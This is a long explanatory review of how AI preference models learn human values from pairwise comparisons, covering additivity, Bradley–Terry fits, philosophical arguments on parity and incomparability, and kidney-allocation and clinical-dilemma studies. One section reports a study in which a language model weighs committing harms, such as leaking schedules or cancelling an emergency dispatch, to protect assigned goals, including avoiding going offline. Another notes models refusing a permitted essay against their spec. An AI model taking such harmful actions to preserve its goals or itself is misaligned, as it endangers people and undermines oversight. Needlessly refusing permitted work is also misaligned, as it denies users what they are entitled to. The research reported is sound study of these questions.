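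Brown answers that this sum counts some things twice. If the value of "X and Y" always equalled the value of X plus the value of Y, then "X and X", which is just X, would be worth twice as much as X. That is possible only if X is worth zero. His corrected rule adds to the value of X only the value of what the combination contains beyond X. The parts can then be statements such as "if she is virtuous, she is happy", which can have a value of their own, and Kant's view becomes consistent with additivity.

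With this correction, some set of parts will add up to the right totals whatever values we give the four combinations. For example, virtuous and happy could be worth 3, virtuous and unhappy 1, vicious and happy 0, and vicious and unhappy 2. The parts can then be the four statements that each rule out one combination, with values of −1, 1, 2 and 0, in the same order. Each combination contains the three statements that rule out the others, so virtuous and happy is worth 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the other three sums also come out right. Brown concludes that additivity, properly defined, puts hardly any constraint on how we value complete situations.

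Giving every combination of features its own term removes the conflict with Kant, but it also removes the ability to predict new combinations, which was the reason for using an additive model. With two features, such a model can fit any values for the four combinations, so knowing three of them doesn't help us predict the fourth. With ten yes-or-no features, it needs 1,024 terms, whereas an ordinary additive model needs only ten weights and can predict combinations it wasn't fitted to. A useful description of values needs features specific enough to keep the same weights across cases, but general enough to recur in many of them.

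Easy comparisons could show us that a description is too coarse if the value's weight changes a lot between cases. People would confidently say that you should return a book to its owner and that you needn't return it to a thief, so a dataset containing both questions would expose the problem. Easy comparisons don't reveal smaller changes. In the earlier example, someone could value a point of honesty at 1 point of benefit at a deathbed and 3 in a job reference, and answer both easy questions the same way in the two settings. But they would give up two points of honesty for three of benefit only at the deathbed.

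### A test on one language model

A researcher can test whether items keep their weights when compared with different items by measuring two sets separately and then setting them against each other. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. They used 14 goals, from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and 18 harmful actions, from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die.

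Jaipersaud and Creager first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms would be worse to commit. They measured its preferences by the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers, averaged over five wordings and both orders of the options. They then fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each set of comparisons, which gave every goal a score for importance and every harm a score for severity. The fitted rankings matched the direction of 99% of the goal comparisons and 98% of the harm comparisons. When some comparisons were left out of the fit, the scores still predicted about 93% of the omitted goal comparisons and 96% of the omitted harm comparisons.

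Next came the conflicts. The researchers paired every goal with every harm, which gave 252 cases in which the model could either commit the harm to protect the goal or refuse and lose the goal. They tried to predict the margin in favour of the harm with a simple formula:

margin = constant + p × importance of the goal − q × severity of the harm

They fitted the constant, p and q on some of the conflicts and predicted the rest. The table shows the R² of those predictions, which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

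| What the prediction uses | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Importance of the goal only | 0.234 |
| Severity of the harm only | 0.302 |
| Both scales, added | 0.558 |
| Both scales, with an interaction between them | 0.592 |
| A separate effect for each goal and each harm, added | 0.810 |
| Separate effects, with an interaction between them | 0.888 |

The formula did about as well when the researchers held out every conflict that involved a particular goal (0.544) or a particular harm (0.557). So a goal's rank among other goals, which was determined without considering any harms, helped to predict what the model would do when that goal conflicted with harms. Letting the effect of importance vary with severity improved the predictions very little.

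However, the rate of exchange between goals and harms depends on the constant and on p and q, which the researchers estimated from conflicts, not from the comparisons within each set. Even when they held a goal back from the fit, they had 234 conflicts involving the other 13 goals. The experiment therefore supports applying a known trade-off to new items, but it doesn't show that anyone could have worked out the trade-off from the comparisons within each set alone.

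The jump from 0.558 to 0.810 also needs explaining. A separate effect for each item is still additive, but it is estimated from the item's results in conflicts rather than from comparisons with its own kind. Some goals may count for more or less against harms than their rank among goals suggests, which would mean that their weights really do fail to carry over. Alternatively, the scales may have the right order but the wrong spacing, because many of the comparisons were lopsided and a near-certain answer gives little information about the size of a margin.

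Adding interactions between particular goals and harms raises R² from 0.810 to 0.888, explaining about two fifths of the variation that the separate effects missed. This matters more for hard trade-offs than the increase suggests, because the 252 conflicts include very unequal ones, and a formula can reach a high R² by getting those roughly right. In a close conflict, a small interaction may be enough to change the answer.

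Jaipersaud and Creager also looked for protected values. Safety training teaches models to avoid whole categories of behaviour, such as deception and coercion, so harms in those categories might have weighed more than their severity scores implied. Giving each category its own adjustment raised the R² only to 0.590, which suggests that no category was protected as a whole.

None of this is evidence about people, because one network produced the goal scale, the harm scale and the verdicts on the conflicts, and it may have learned a simple rule for combining scores that people don't follow. The finding is more relevant to how a preference model would use people's easy judgements. If models tend to combine values additively, one trained on those judgements may confidently apply fixed weights to hard cases, even where the people who supplied the judgements would weigh things differently.

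### How people say they weigh things

Interviews give some idea of what people do when features appear in new combinations. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to choose between kidney patients and explain their choices. All 20 judged two of the controversial pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had used, splitting 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

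Half of the participants did not count each unit of a feature equally, for example because they used thresholds. One thought that a patient with two children should not get more weight than a patient with one, because losing a parent is so terrible even for one child. Some gave weight to time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

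Keswani and colleagues take such thresholds as evidence against the linear models that researchers usually fit to moral choices. The thresholds do rule out a model in which every dependant or year adds the same amount. But they don't show that one feature's worth depends on another, because an additive model can allow the first dependant to add a great deal and the second nothing.

Ignoring small differences causes a deeper problem, because it can make someone's choices circular. One participant ignored a two-year gap in waiting time because it was small, and decided by the years of life each patient would gain. Imagine someone who always does this, but gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer when the gap is more than two years. Ana has waited three years and would gain 20 years of life, Ben has waited five and would gain 15, and Cara has waited seven and would gain 10. Ana beats Ben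 and Ben beats Cara, because each pair's waiting times are only two years apart. But Cara beats Ana, because she has waited four years longer. No scoring function, additive or not, can reproduce all three choices.

Two participants described a real interaction, in which a patient's children mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to make that likely. A finer description easily fixes this interaction, since "young children who would lose a parent" could have a steady weight, but the researcher has to know to ask for the children's ages.

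Another participant said they put more weight on the waiting list in one of the pairs because its two patients were closer on everything else. This is weaker evidence of a change in weight than it sounds, because a feature with a fixed weight has more influence on the choice when the other differences are smaller, and a person could easily describe that as giving it more weight.

The interviews also suggest that people may decide easy and hard cases in different ways. When everything they cared about favoured one patient, participants chose quickly, and Keswani and colleagues observed that their explanations didn't reveal which feature mattered most. That became clear only when the features conflicted. In those cases, some participants added up points for each patient, while others fell back on a single feature. One of the latter, who called the choice really difficult, decided by the years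 the patient would live. Another judged that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longest. If people use a tie-breaking rule only when they are stuck, it can't be learned from their answers to easy cases, however many are collected.

Twenty people's accounts of their own reasoning are limited evidence, and people can be wrong about why they chose as they did. Four of the twenty changed their minds during the interview about whether some feature mattered. Simple models still predicted most choices in the second kidney study, perhaps because most randomly drawn pairs are so lopsided that a model can predict the choice even with somewhat wrong weights.

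### From values in the abstract to values in conflict

Many surveys ask about values without describing a particular case. A ranking from such a survey would be easy to collect, and studies of language models have compared such rankings with what the same models do in specific situations.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. Each model first answered a standard questionnaire with 40 short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants everyone to be treated equally. It then responded to stories in which two of the values clashed, such as a government plan to prevent terrorism through mass surveillance, which sets security against self-direction. Another model scored how strongly each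 response expressed a value, from 1 to 6, and the researchers adjusted the scores to measure each value's standing relative to the others.

| Value | Average change from questionnaire to conflicts | Models that moved in this direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence (care for people close to you) | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
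| Universalism (care for all people and nature) | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Achievement and security did not shift in a consistent direction, with five models moving each way. The relative standing of tradition and conformity changed by nearly 1.8 points on a six-point scale, even though Schwartz's theory places them close together as values with compatible aims. Ranking these two from the questionnaire could therefore easily give the wrong order for the stories.

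The models may not have changed how much weight they gave any value. The researchers used a theory to decide which values clashed, and they chose the stories, so conformity may have fallen because the options that expressed it were unattractive in those particular plots. A questionnaire item about equal treatment and a story about a company's ethics also put different amounts of a value at stake. A cleaner test would keep the story and the amounts fixed and change one other feature at a time. But anyone who applies an abstract ranking to real cases faces the same differences in what is at stake, and the ranking contains no information about them.

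A second comparison is more favourable to easy judgements. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often each one won. They made a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, like whether to lie to save a sick child. When the models had to pick a side every time, the rank correlation between the two rankings (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) varied widely from model to model.

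The researchers then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and left those answers out of the ranking. The models gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. For many models, the ranking made from the remaining judgements predicted choices in the dilemmas much better than the ranking that included forced guesses. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This improvement is roughly what we would expect if the case for learning from easy comparisons is right.

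The correlation improved only when the models had to choose an answer in the dilemmas. When they could decline there too, many of them usually did, which left too few firm choices for a stable ranking, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. The higher correlation therefore reflects choices that many of the models would not have made if they could have answered "it depends".

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own abstract ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. A few models then followed their ranking more closely, but many, including all the Claude models, followed it less closely. A ranked list of 16 values gives little guidance in a dilemma, since even a complete ranking by importance leaves many trade-offs unresolved.

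## Whether a hard case has a correct ranking to learn

Many of the language models that Mahajan and colleagues tested answered "depends" when that option was available. A preference model can't give that answer, because its scores rank practically every pair it is given. If some hard cases have no correct ranking, the model's rankings of them are by-products of how it works, however good its training data is.

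Philosophers disagree about whether there are such cases. Much of the debate turns on what happens when one of the options gets slightly better.

### Why a hard choice isn't a tie

If the mother whose better-paid job would take away most of her evenings with her children thinks carefully and judges that neither option is better, the two may still not be equally good. If they were exactly equal in value, anything better than one would be better than the other, so an extra $1,000 a year in salary would settle the choice in favour of the job. Yet she may well be as torn with the extra money as she was without it.

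This is the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets it out for any options A and B, with A+ as a slightly improved version of A:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, because if they were, A+ would be better than B.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Duncan Luce presented a version of the argument that concerned preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Joseph Raz later applied the argument to a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

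Someone hesitating between two nearly identical photographs, however, would take whichever one a retoucher improved. A small improvement can therefore distinguish a near-tie from a hard trade-off, which a 50–50 choice rate can't do.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent the mother's reaction. Suppose people in her position split evenly between the job and the evenings, a margin of 0, and 99% prefer the job with the extra $1,000 to the same job without it, a margin of 4.6. Margins add up, so the easy salary comparison leads the model to predict that 99% would give up their evenings for the improved job. If the training data also included people's real answers about the improved job and the evenings, the fitted scores would be a compromise that matched none of the three choice rates. A dataset of easy pairs would leave those answers out.

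### Four explanations of the hesitation

One reply is that the mother is wrong at step 1, because either one option is better or they are exactly equal, and she can't tell which. Very different things are hard to compare, so her judgement that neither is better deserves little trust. The philosopher Donald Regan raised this kind of objection to Raz. If he is right, hard cases have a correct ranking and a model could in principle find it.

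Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a coffee and a tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You don't seem to be missing any fact about your own taste. Regan's side could concede this for drinks but still attribute hard choices between careers to ignorance, so Chang also imagines an appointments committee that has read everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for that conclusion, and anyone who thinks it mistaken must explain why careful people make the same mistake so regularly.

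Chang also has a version that doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Suppose we vary the salary of a legal career a dollar at a time. The legal career is better than a career in philosophy if the salary is high enough, and worse if it is too low. If a single dollar can't turn the worse career into the better one, then at some salary in between neither is better. The careers can't be equal at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make law worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would turn the worse career into the better one after all. But anyone who believes in a hidden exact rate of exchange will say that one particular dollar does make the difference and that we can't tell which.

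Raz concluded that the options in such cases are incomparable. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) defines this as its being false that one option is better, false that it is worse and false that they are equally good. One of Raz's examples is an offer of a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. He thinks people find the offer insulting partly because refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of being a companion. But he doesn't think companionship is worth more than any sum, because then everyone who took the money would be acting against reason. This suggests another reading of the protected values that Baron and Leshner studied, in which a refusal to trade expresses no weight at all. If that reading is right, a model that records the refusal as a win by an enormous margin misrepresents it.

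Chang accepts that in some hard cases none of the three usual relations holds, but she thinks the options are still comparable. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they aren't equally creative either. Imagine a row of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse in one respect than the one before. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is clearly more creative. Chang thinks that a small change in a single respect can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with each sculptor back up the row, including Michelangelo. She calls this fourth way of being related "on a par".

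This looks like the old puzzle in which a single grain of sand must be a heap, because removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chang replies that "comparable" may not be vague in the way "heap" is, since things don't seem to be more or less comparable. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) argues that this defence fails. Chang also restricts her principle to values that people can balance against each other, and someone who agrees with Raz may deny that companionship and money can be balanced in this way.

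If parity exists, it complicates learning from past choices. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them and thereby create a new reason for choosing it. So there may be no correct answer for a dataset to contain before the mother commits.

John Broome attributes hard cases to vagueness. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), he asks whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge. The answer depends on the relative weights of size, setting and technical achievement, and he thinks these weights are not exact. His later *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* treats a vague word as having a set of precise versions. One thing is definitely better than another if it is better on every precise version of "better". In a hard case the versions disagree, so it is neither true nor false that the job is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008)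 points out that the argument can't distinguish this from incomparability. The mother may feel that the improved job isn't better than her evenings when in fact it just isn't definitely better.

Broome originally supported his view with a principle about prizes. If it is false that Wye is a greater Australian than Exe, but not false that Exe is greater than Wye, the prize should obviously go to Exe, so Exe must be greater. The principle rules out a zone of true incomparability with vague boundaries. Broome has since accepted a counterexample from Elson, who prefers large countries for holidays but doesn't care how large. France is a borderline case of a large country, and Ireland is definitely not large. So Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France might be better than Ireland but isn't definitely better. Broome now treats the principle as evidence for vagueness rather than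 proof.

None of these arguments is decisive, but only the view that we are ignorant of a hidden fact guarantees that there is a ranking for a model to learn. If the comparison is vague instead, the job becomes better on more of the precise versions as the salary rises, so a score between 0 and 1 could at least describe how close it is to being definitely better.

### Preferences with gaps

A developer can set aside the metaphysics and still ask whether a person's own preferences cover every pair of options. Standard utility theory assumes that they do, an assumption called completeness. Robert Aumann dropped it in 1962 and showed that, under certain conditions, a single utility function can still give A a higher number than B whenever the person prefers A to B. However, A may also get the higher number when the person has no preference either way, so nobody can tell from the function alone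 which pairs the person ranked. At best, a preference model trained on easy comparisons has the same limitation, and a higher score for A doesn't establish that the person prefers A.

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of utility functions that must all agree. For options with uncertain results, each function is averaged over the possible outcomes. They proved that, given some conditions on how people rank gambles, there is a set U such that

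A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U

In the earlier example of an assistant whose answers differ in benefit and honesty, suppose a person's set contains two functions, 5 × benefit + honesty and benefit + 5 × honesty. Giving up one point of honesty for six of benefit raises the first by 29 and the second by 1, so the person favours the trade. Giving up two points of honesty for three of benefit raises the first by 13 and lowers the second by 7, so the person has no preference. Adding another point of benefit improves this second trade under both functions, but the changes are now +18 and −6, so the person still has no preference. Two functions therefore reproduce the small-improvement pattern, which a single function can't do.

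The arithmetic is the same as in the test for necessary preference, where the range of weights expressed the analyst's ignorance and more answers could narrow it. But in this case the person has no exact weights, only a range. If a researcher makes them choose anyway, their answers will still narrow the fitted range, and it will look as if the researcher has discovered exact weights.

Score ranges, though seemingly simpler, can't represent the mother's choice if a small improvement to either option doesn't settle it. Suppose each option has a range of scores, like an error bar, and two options are ranked only when their ranges don't overlap. The improved job's range must lie entirely above the original job's but still overlap the evenings' range, so the evenings' range must reach higher than the original job's. The range for slightly better evenings must lie entirely above the range for the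 original evenings, so the better evenings would clearly beat the original job, and the small improvement would settle the choice. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that such ranges can't represent parity either.

A set of functions can also rank gambles sensibly. The philosopher Caspar Hare imagined two bets on a fair coin. The first pays a slightly improved A on heads and a slightly improved B on tails, while the second pays B on heads and A on tails. Suppose A and B are unranked, and a small improvement to either doesn't change that. Then neither bet has the better prize, whichever way the coin lands. But every function in the set gives the first bet a higher average, because both bets offer equal chances of A and B, and the first improves both.

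### Letting people toss a coin

Most preference datasets can't show whether people's preferences have gaps, because the people who supply them have to choose one of the options. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while the other group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

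In the group that had to choose, 83% of the answers went to the more popular patient. In the group that could also flip a coin, 62% did, 8% went to the less popular patient and 30% were coin flips. If people flipped coins only when they had no preference, they would choose at random without a coin, and the more popular patient would get about 77% of the forced answers. The actual 83% implies that, if the groups were otherwise alike, roughly 70% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to that patient. Many people who would rather leave a decision to chance therefore still favour one patient when they have to choose. Discarding the coin flips would overestimate the more popular patient's share of forced answers, at 89%.

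McElfresh and colleagues mention a more troubling case, in which two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose a patient overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most of those who were also allowed to flip a coin did so. The forced version is an easy comparison by the definition used here, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. Yet most people apparently didn't think one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney. A model trained on the forced answers would learn a confident preference that its annotators might reject.

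In a larger study, 132 people answered 40 such questions with the coin available. The researchers tested five explanations for when each person would use it: the patients are nearly equal in value, they are very unequal, both are unattractive, both are attractive, or neither is better on every feature. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, near-equality predicted its use best for 29, two attractive patients for 22, and a neural network for another 30. The model based on the last explanation, conflict between features, predicted best for nobody, but it was crude because it used only the feature on which each patient compared worst.

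The differences were small. For a typical person, the near-equality model assigned a probability of about 43% to the answers they chose, compared with 41% for a standard choice model and 33% for guessing among three responses. The study is better evidence that people toss coins for different reasons than it is for any particular reason. Some may have thought a lottery fairer, or wanted to avoid responsibility for the decision, and neither motive shows how they value the patients.

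### Language models that rarely hesitate

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 language models 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. Most models gave uncertain answers, though some showed clear preferences.

More recent models are very decisive, at least in medicine. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. They asked 12 models about each case ten times, with the usual randomness in the output, and 25 American physicians answered once each.

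In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the physicians' votes. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The average correlation between how much physicians disagreed on a case and how much a model's answers varied was about zero. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options.

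The results show that asking one model repeatedly won't reveal how contested a case is. They don't show that models are more consistent than an individual doctor, because a group can be split even when its members mostly repeat their own answers, as in the kidney studies.

The models responded to more than surface wording. Paraphrasing the value-laden sentences changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the same question, while reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%. But consistency is weak evidence of a correct ranking when different models are consistent in different ways. Four of them, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave the patient's autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, whereas the physicians as a group gave it 44%. The weights also depended on who had labelled the options. When other physicians relabelled which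 values each option served, the order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models.

Training can create this kind of consistency out of an almost even split. If a developer trains a language model against a reward model and the training fully succeeds, then for any two answers

new odds = old odds × exp(margin / β)

where β is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point. Say that people prefer A to B 55% of the time, which is a margin of 0.2, and that the model was originally equally likely to give either answer. With β at 0.05, the new odds are exp(4), or about 55 to 1, and the model answers A 98% of the time. The reward model had correctly learned that people were almost evenly divided, but training turned a slight majority into a firm answer. AI companies don't publish enough about their methods to show whether this happened to the models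 in the clinical study. It does mean that a model could answer with the same steadiness whether a case had a correct ranking or not.

Comparing several models is more informative than questioning one repeatedly. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated over 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and another model scored each response from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. The scores diverged substantially across most of the models in more than 70,000 cases.

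Five of the models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow a published document called the Model Spec. The researchers had three language models judge whether each response complied with the Model Spec, and used the majority verdict. The table gives the results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Requests | At least one OpenAI model fails | All five fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
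| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five models respond in very different ways and all of them fail, perhaps no response could have complied. When Zhang and colleagues read the cases, they found rules in the document that conflicted. Some requests were risky but might have had a legitimate purpose, so helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. In other cases the document had a gap. For example, when a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. All the responses complied, and nothing in the document favoured the more helpful ones.

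Models trained on the same document are a little like a sample of the scoring functions compatible with it, so where they disagree, the document may not settle the ranking. Disagreement is an imperfect signal, though. All five failed in under 10% of cases even where they disagreed most, and pairs of judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Agreement between models can also mislead. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the document they should have presented views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, probably because they had learned the same habit from somewhere else.

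### What a model could report instead

Sometimes a system has to choose before the disagreement is settled, for example because a donated kidney stays usable for only a short time. But a widely used model may then give thousands of patients the same answer to a question on which doctors are split. An individual doctor's choice doesn't carry this risk, because a patient who dislikes that doctor's priorities can ask another.

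Giving a probability would be more candid, as long as users know what it measures. "72% for palliative care" could mean that 72% of physicians would recommend it, that it has a 72% chance of being the right choice, or, on Broome's view, that it is better on 72% of the ways of making "better" precise. Ordinary preference training teaches a model to estimate something like the share of people who would choose an option, but a patient would probably read the number as the chance that the option is right.

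Reporting the disagreement avoids that confusion. An assistant could tell the patient that 18 of 25 physicians recommended palliative care and seven did not, and explain what each side thought important. In the clinical study, models' explanations already covered 86% of the relevant values on average, giving equal weight to the two sides, but the models then recommended one option without indicating how doctors divide. Such a count is less useful to someone like the mother with the job offer, who is torn about her own life and may not care what strangers would choose.

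For her, the most accurate output may be that neither option is better, along with what she would give up by choosing each. Many theorists hold that she may then choose either, since neither is worse. But a series of such choices can leave someone with a worse option than one they passed up. Broome adapts an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student in occupied France was torn between looking after his mother and escaping to join the Free French. On the first day, the student can stay or take a fairly safe route to Britain, and he stays. The next day only a dangerous route is left, and he takes it. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but he has taken the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

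Broome thinks vagueness explains the mistake. On every precise version of "better", the safe route is better than the dangerous one, so either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route. One of the student's choices was therefore wrong, even if nothing determines which. An assistant that treated each day's question separately could lead a user into the same mistake. To avoid this, it would have to keep a record of the options the user had turned down and compare each new option with them.

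## Choosing comparisons that are easy to answer and still informative

Suppose a person has definite value weights and a researcher only has to find them. Each question takes the person's time and attention, so the researcher wants to learn as much as possible from each answer. But the questions people answer most reliably tend to be the least informative.

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) gives an example with three phone plans. Plan A costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte of data, plan B costs $10.95 plus $4.45, and plan C costs $32 plus $1.60. Choosing between A and B is easy, but picking A shows only that someone expects to use more than 0.05 gigabytes a month. The harder choice between B and C can be far more informative, because picking C shows that someone expects to use more than about 7.4 gigabytes.

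### Why survey designers prefer close calls

Market researchers and health economists have long run surveys in which people choose between products or treatments described by several features. They fit a model much like Bradley–Terry to the choices to estimate a weight for each feature. Designers used to write the questions as if they knew nothing about the weights. *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) showed that a rough guess at the weights helps because designers can use it to make the options in each question about equally attractive. In five designs, this "utility balance" cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10–50%. The savings were smaller, but still substantial, when the initial guesses were badly wrong.

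Comparing options of similar value is informative because an answer reveals most about the margin between them when it could go either way. Unanimous answers are uninformative for the same reason. But balance isn't enough, because two identical options are perfectly balanced and comparing them reveals nothing. Huber and Zwerina therefore trade balance off against other requirements, such as having the options differ on as many features as possible.

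Choosing balanced pairs can bias the results when people rate how strongly they prefer an option instead of just choosing one. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied a popular program that used each person's earlier ratings to pick the next question. The program looked for the pair that seemed most balanced, but the earlier ratings contained mistakes, so the pair it found was usually less balanced than it looked. The correction that followed tended to raise the estimated weights, small ones proportionally more than large ones. In a survey about laptop bags, the average estimated value of a handle was about $28 with the program's questions and about $16 with a fixed set. Different people answered the two sets, so chance may explain part of the gap. Hauser and Toubia found no such bias when people simply chose. A researcher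 who asks for strength of preference, to get information that obvious choices don't provide, should therefore not pick the questions this way.

Close calls might also make people answer more erratically, which would reduce the savings, but the evidence is conflicting. In *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, Swait and Adamowicz (1999) analysed ten datasets of choices about things such as yoghurt, commuting and moose-hunting sites. They estimated how the noise in people's judgements varied with how evenly matched the options were, which they measured by entropy. Entropy is zero when one option is certain to be chosen and highest when all are equally likely to be. In four datasets the noise peaked at middling levels of entropy, in four it fell steadily as the options became more evenly matched, and in two there was no clear effect. Yet in six earlier case studies, reported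 in *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior*, Swait and Adamowicz (1996) had found that choices were nearly random when questions were either very easy or very hard.

The measure itself may be part of the problem. Entropy is equally high for two photographs taken a second apart and for a choice between a better-paid job and evenings with one's children. Shubatt and Yang separate these cases by assuming that a comparison gets easier as this ratio rises:

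difference in overall value / sum of the differences on each feature, ignoring their direction

For someone who uses ten gigabytes a month, plan A is $9.95 cheaper than plan B. It costs $0.05 more in fees and $10 less in data, so the ratio is 9.95/10.05, or 0.99. Plan C is $7.45 cheaper than plan B, which is nearly as large a saving, but it costs $21.05 more in fees and $28.50 less in data, so the ratio is only 0.15.

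Shubatt and Yang tested this on goods whose features had values set by the experimenters, so one option was known to be better. People made over four times as many mistakes on the pairs with the lowest ratios as on those with the highest. *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* similarly found, across a million choices between lotteries, that complexity made choices substantially noisier and that the most important component of complexity was how dissimilar the lotteries were.

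### What surveys use obvious pairs for

The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every feature. Survey designers call the worse option dominated. They mostly leave such pairs out of the questions they use to estimate weights, but may add one to check that people are paying attention. In the bowel cancer screening survey reported in *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening*, each participant answered eight ordinary questions and one with a dominated option.

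In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of each professional group failed even this test by choosing a dominated job. The researchers kept these people in the data because an odd answer may follow from a legitimate rule, such as distrusting an offer that looks too good.

Dominated pairs, in which the values don't conflict, can help researchers estimate how often people answer by mistake, though they can't show how people weigh one value against another. Researchers can then correct for the way these mistakes make large margins look smaller. This may be the best use of dominated pairs in a dataset of obvious judgements.

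### Easy for the person, unpredictable for the learner

Close calls are informative because the researcher can't predict the answer. But the person doesn't have to find the question difficult. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, built a method on this distinction for teaching robots what their users want. A program keeps a list of the weights the user might have, and picks the question with the largest value of

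information = learner's uncertainty about the answer − person's expected uncertainty when answering

Both uncertainties are in bits, so a fair coin toss counts as 1 and a certain answer as 0. The first term is high when the program can't predict the user's answer, and the second is high when the user would hesitate whatever their weights.

Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the formula with two questions. In the first, the user is equally likely to pick either option, whatever their weights. In the second, half of the possible weights make the user almost certain to pick the first option, and the other half the second. The program can't predict the answer to either question, so its uncertainty is 1 bit both times. The user's own uncertainty is 1 bit in the first question and about 0 in the second, so the first question provides no information and the second provides about 1 bit. An older method,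 called volume removal, rates the two questions as equally good. Under that method, even a question with two identical options would get the best possible score.

The same calculation works for the assistant whose answers vary in benefit and honesty. Suppose a point of benefit has a weight of 1, and the researcher thinks a point of honesty is equally likely to have a weight of 1 or 2. With Bradley–Terry choice probabilities, the results in bits are:

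| Question | Learner's uncertainty | Person's expected uncertainty | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gain 5 points of benefit, lose 1 of honesty | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Gain 3 points of benefit, lose 2 of honesty | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Gain 30 points of benefit, lose 20 of honesty | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The 5-for-1 trade is easy for the person, but the researcher already knows what they will say, so it provides about a thirtieth as much information as the 3-for-2 trade. The 30-for-20 trade is even easier for the person, yet the researcher has no idea which option they will choose.

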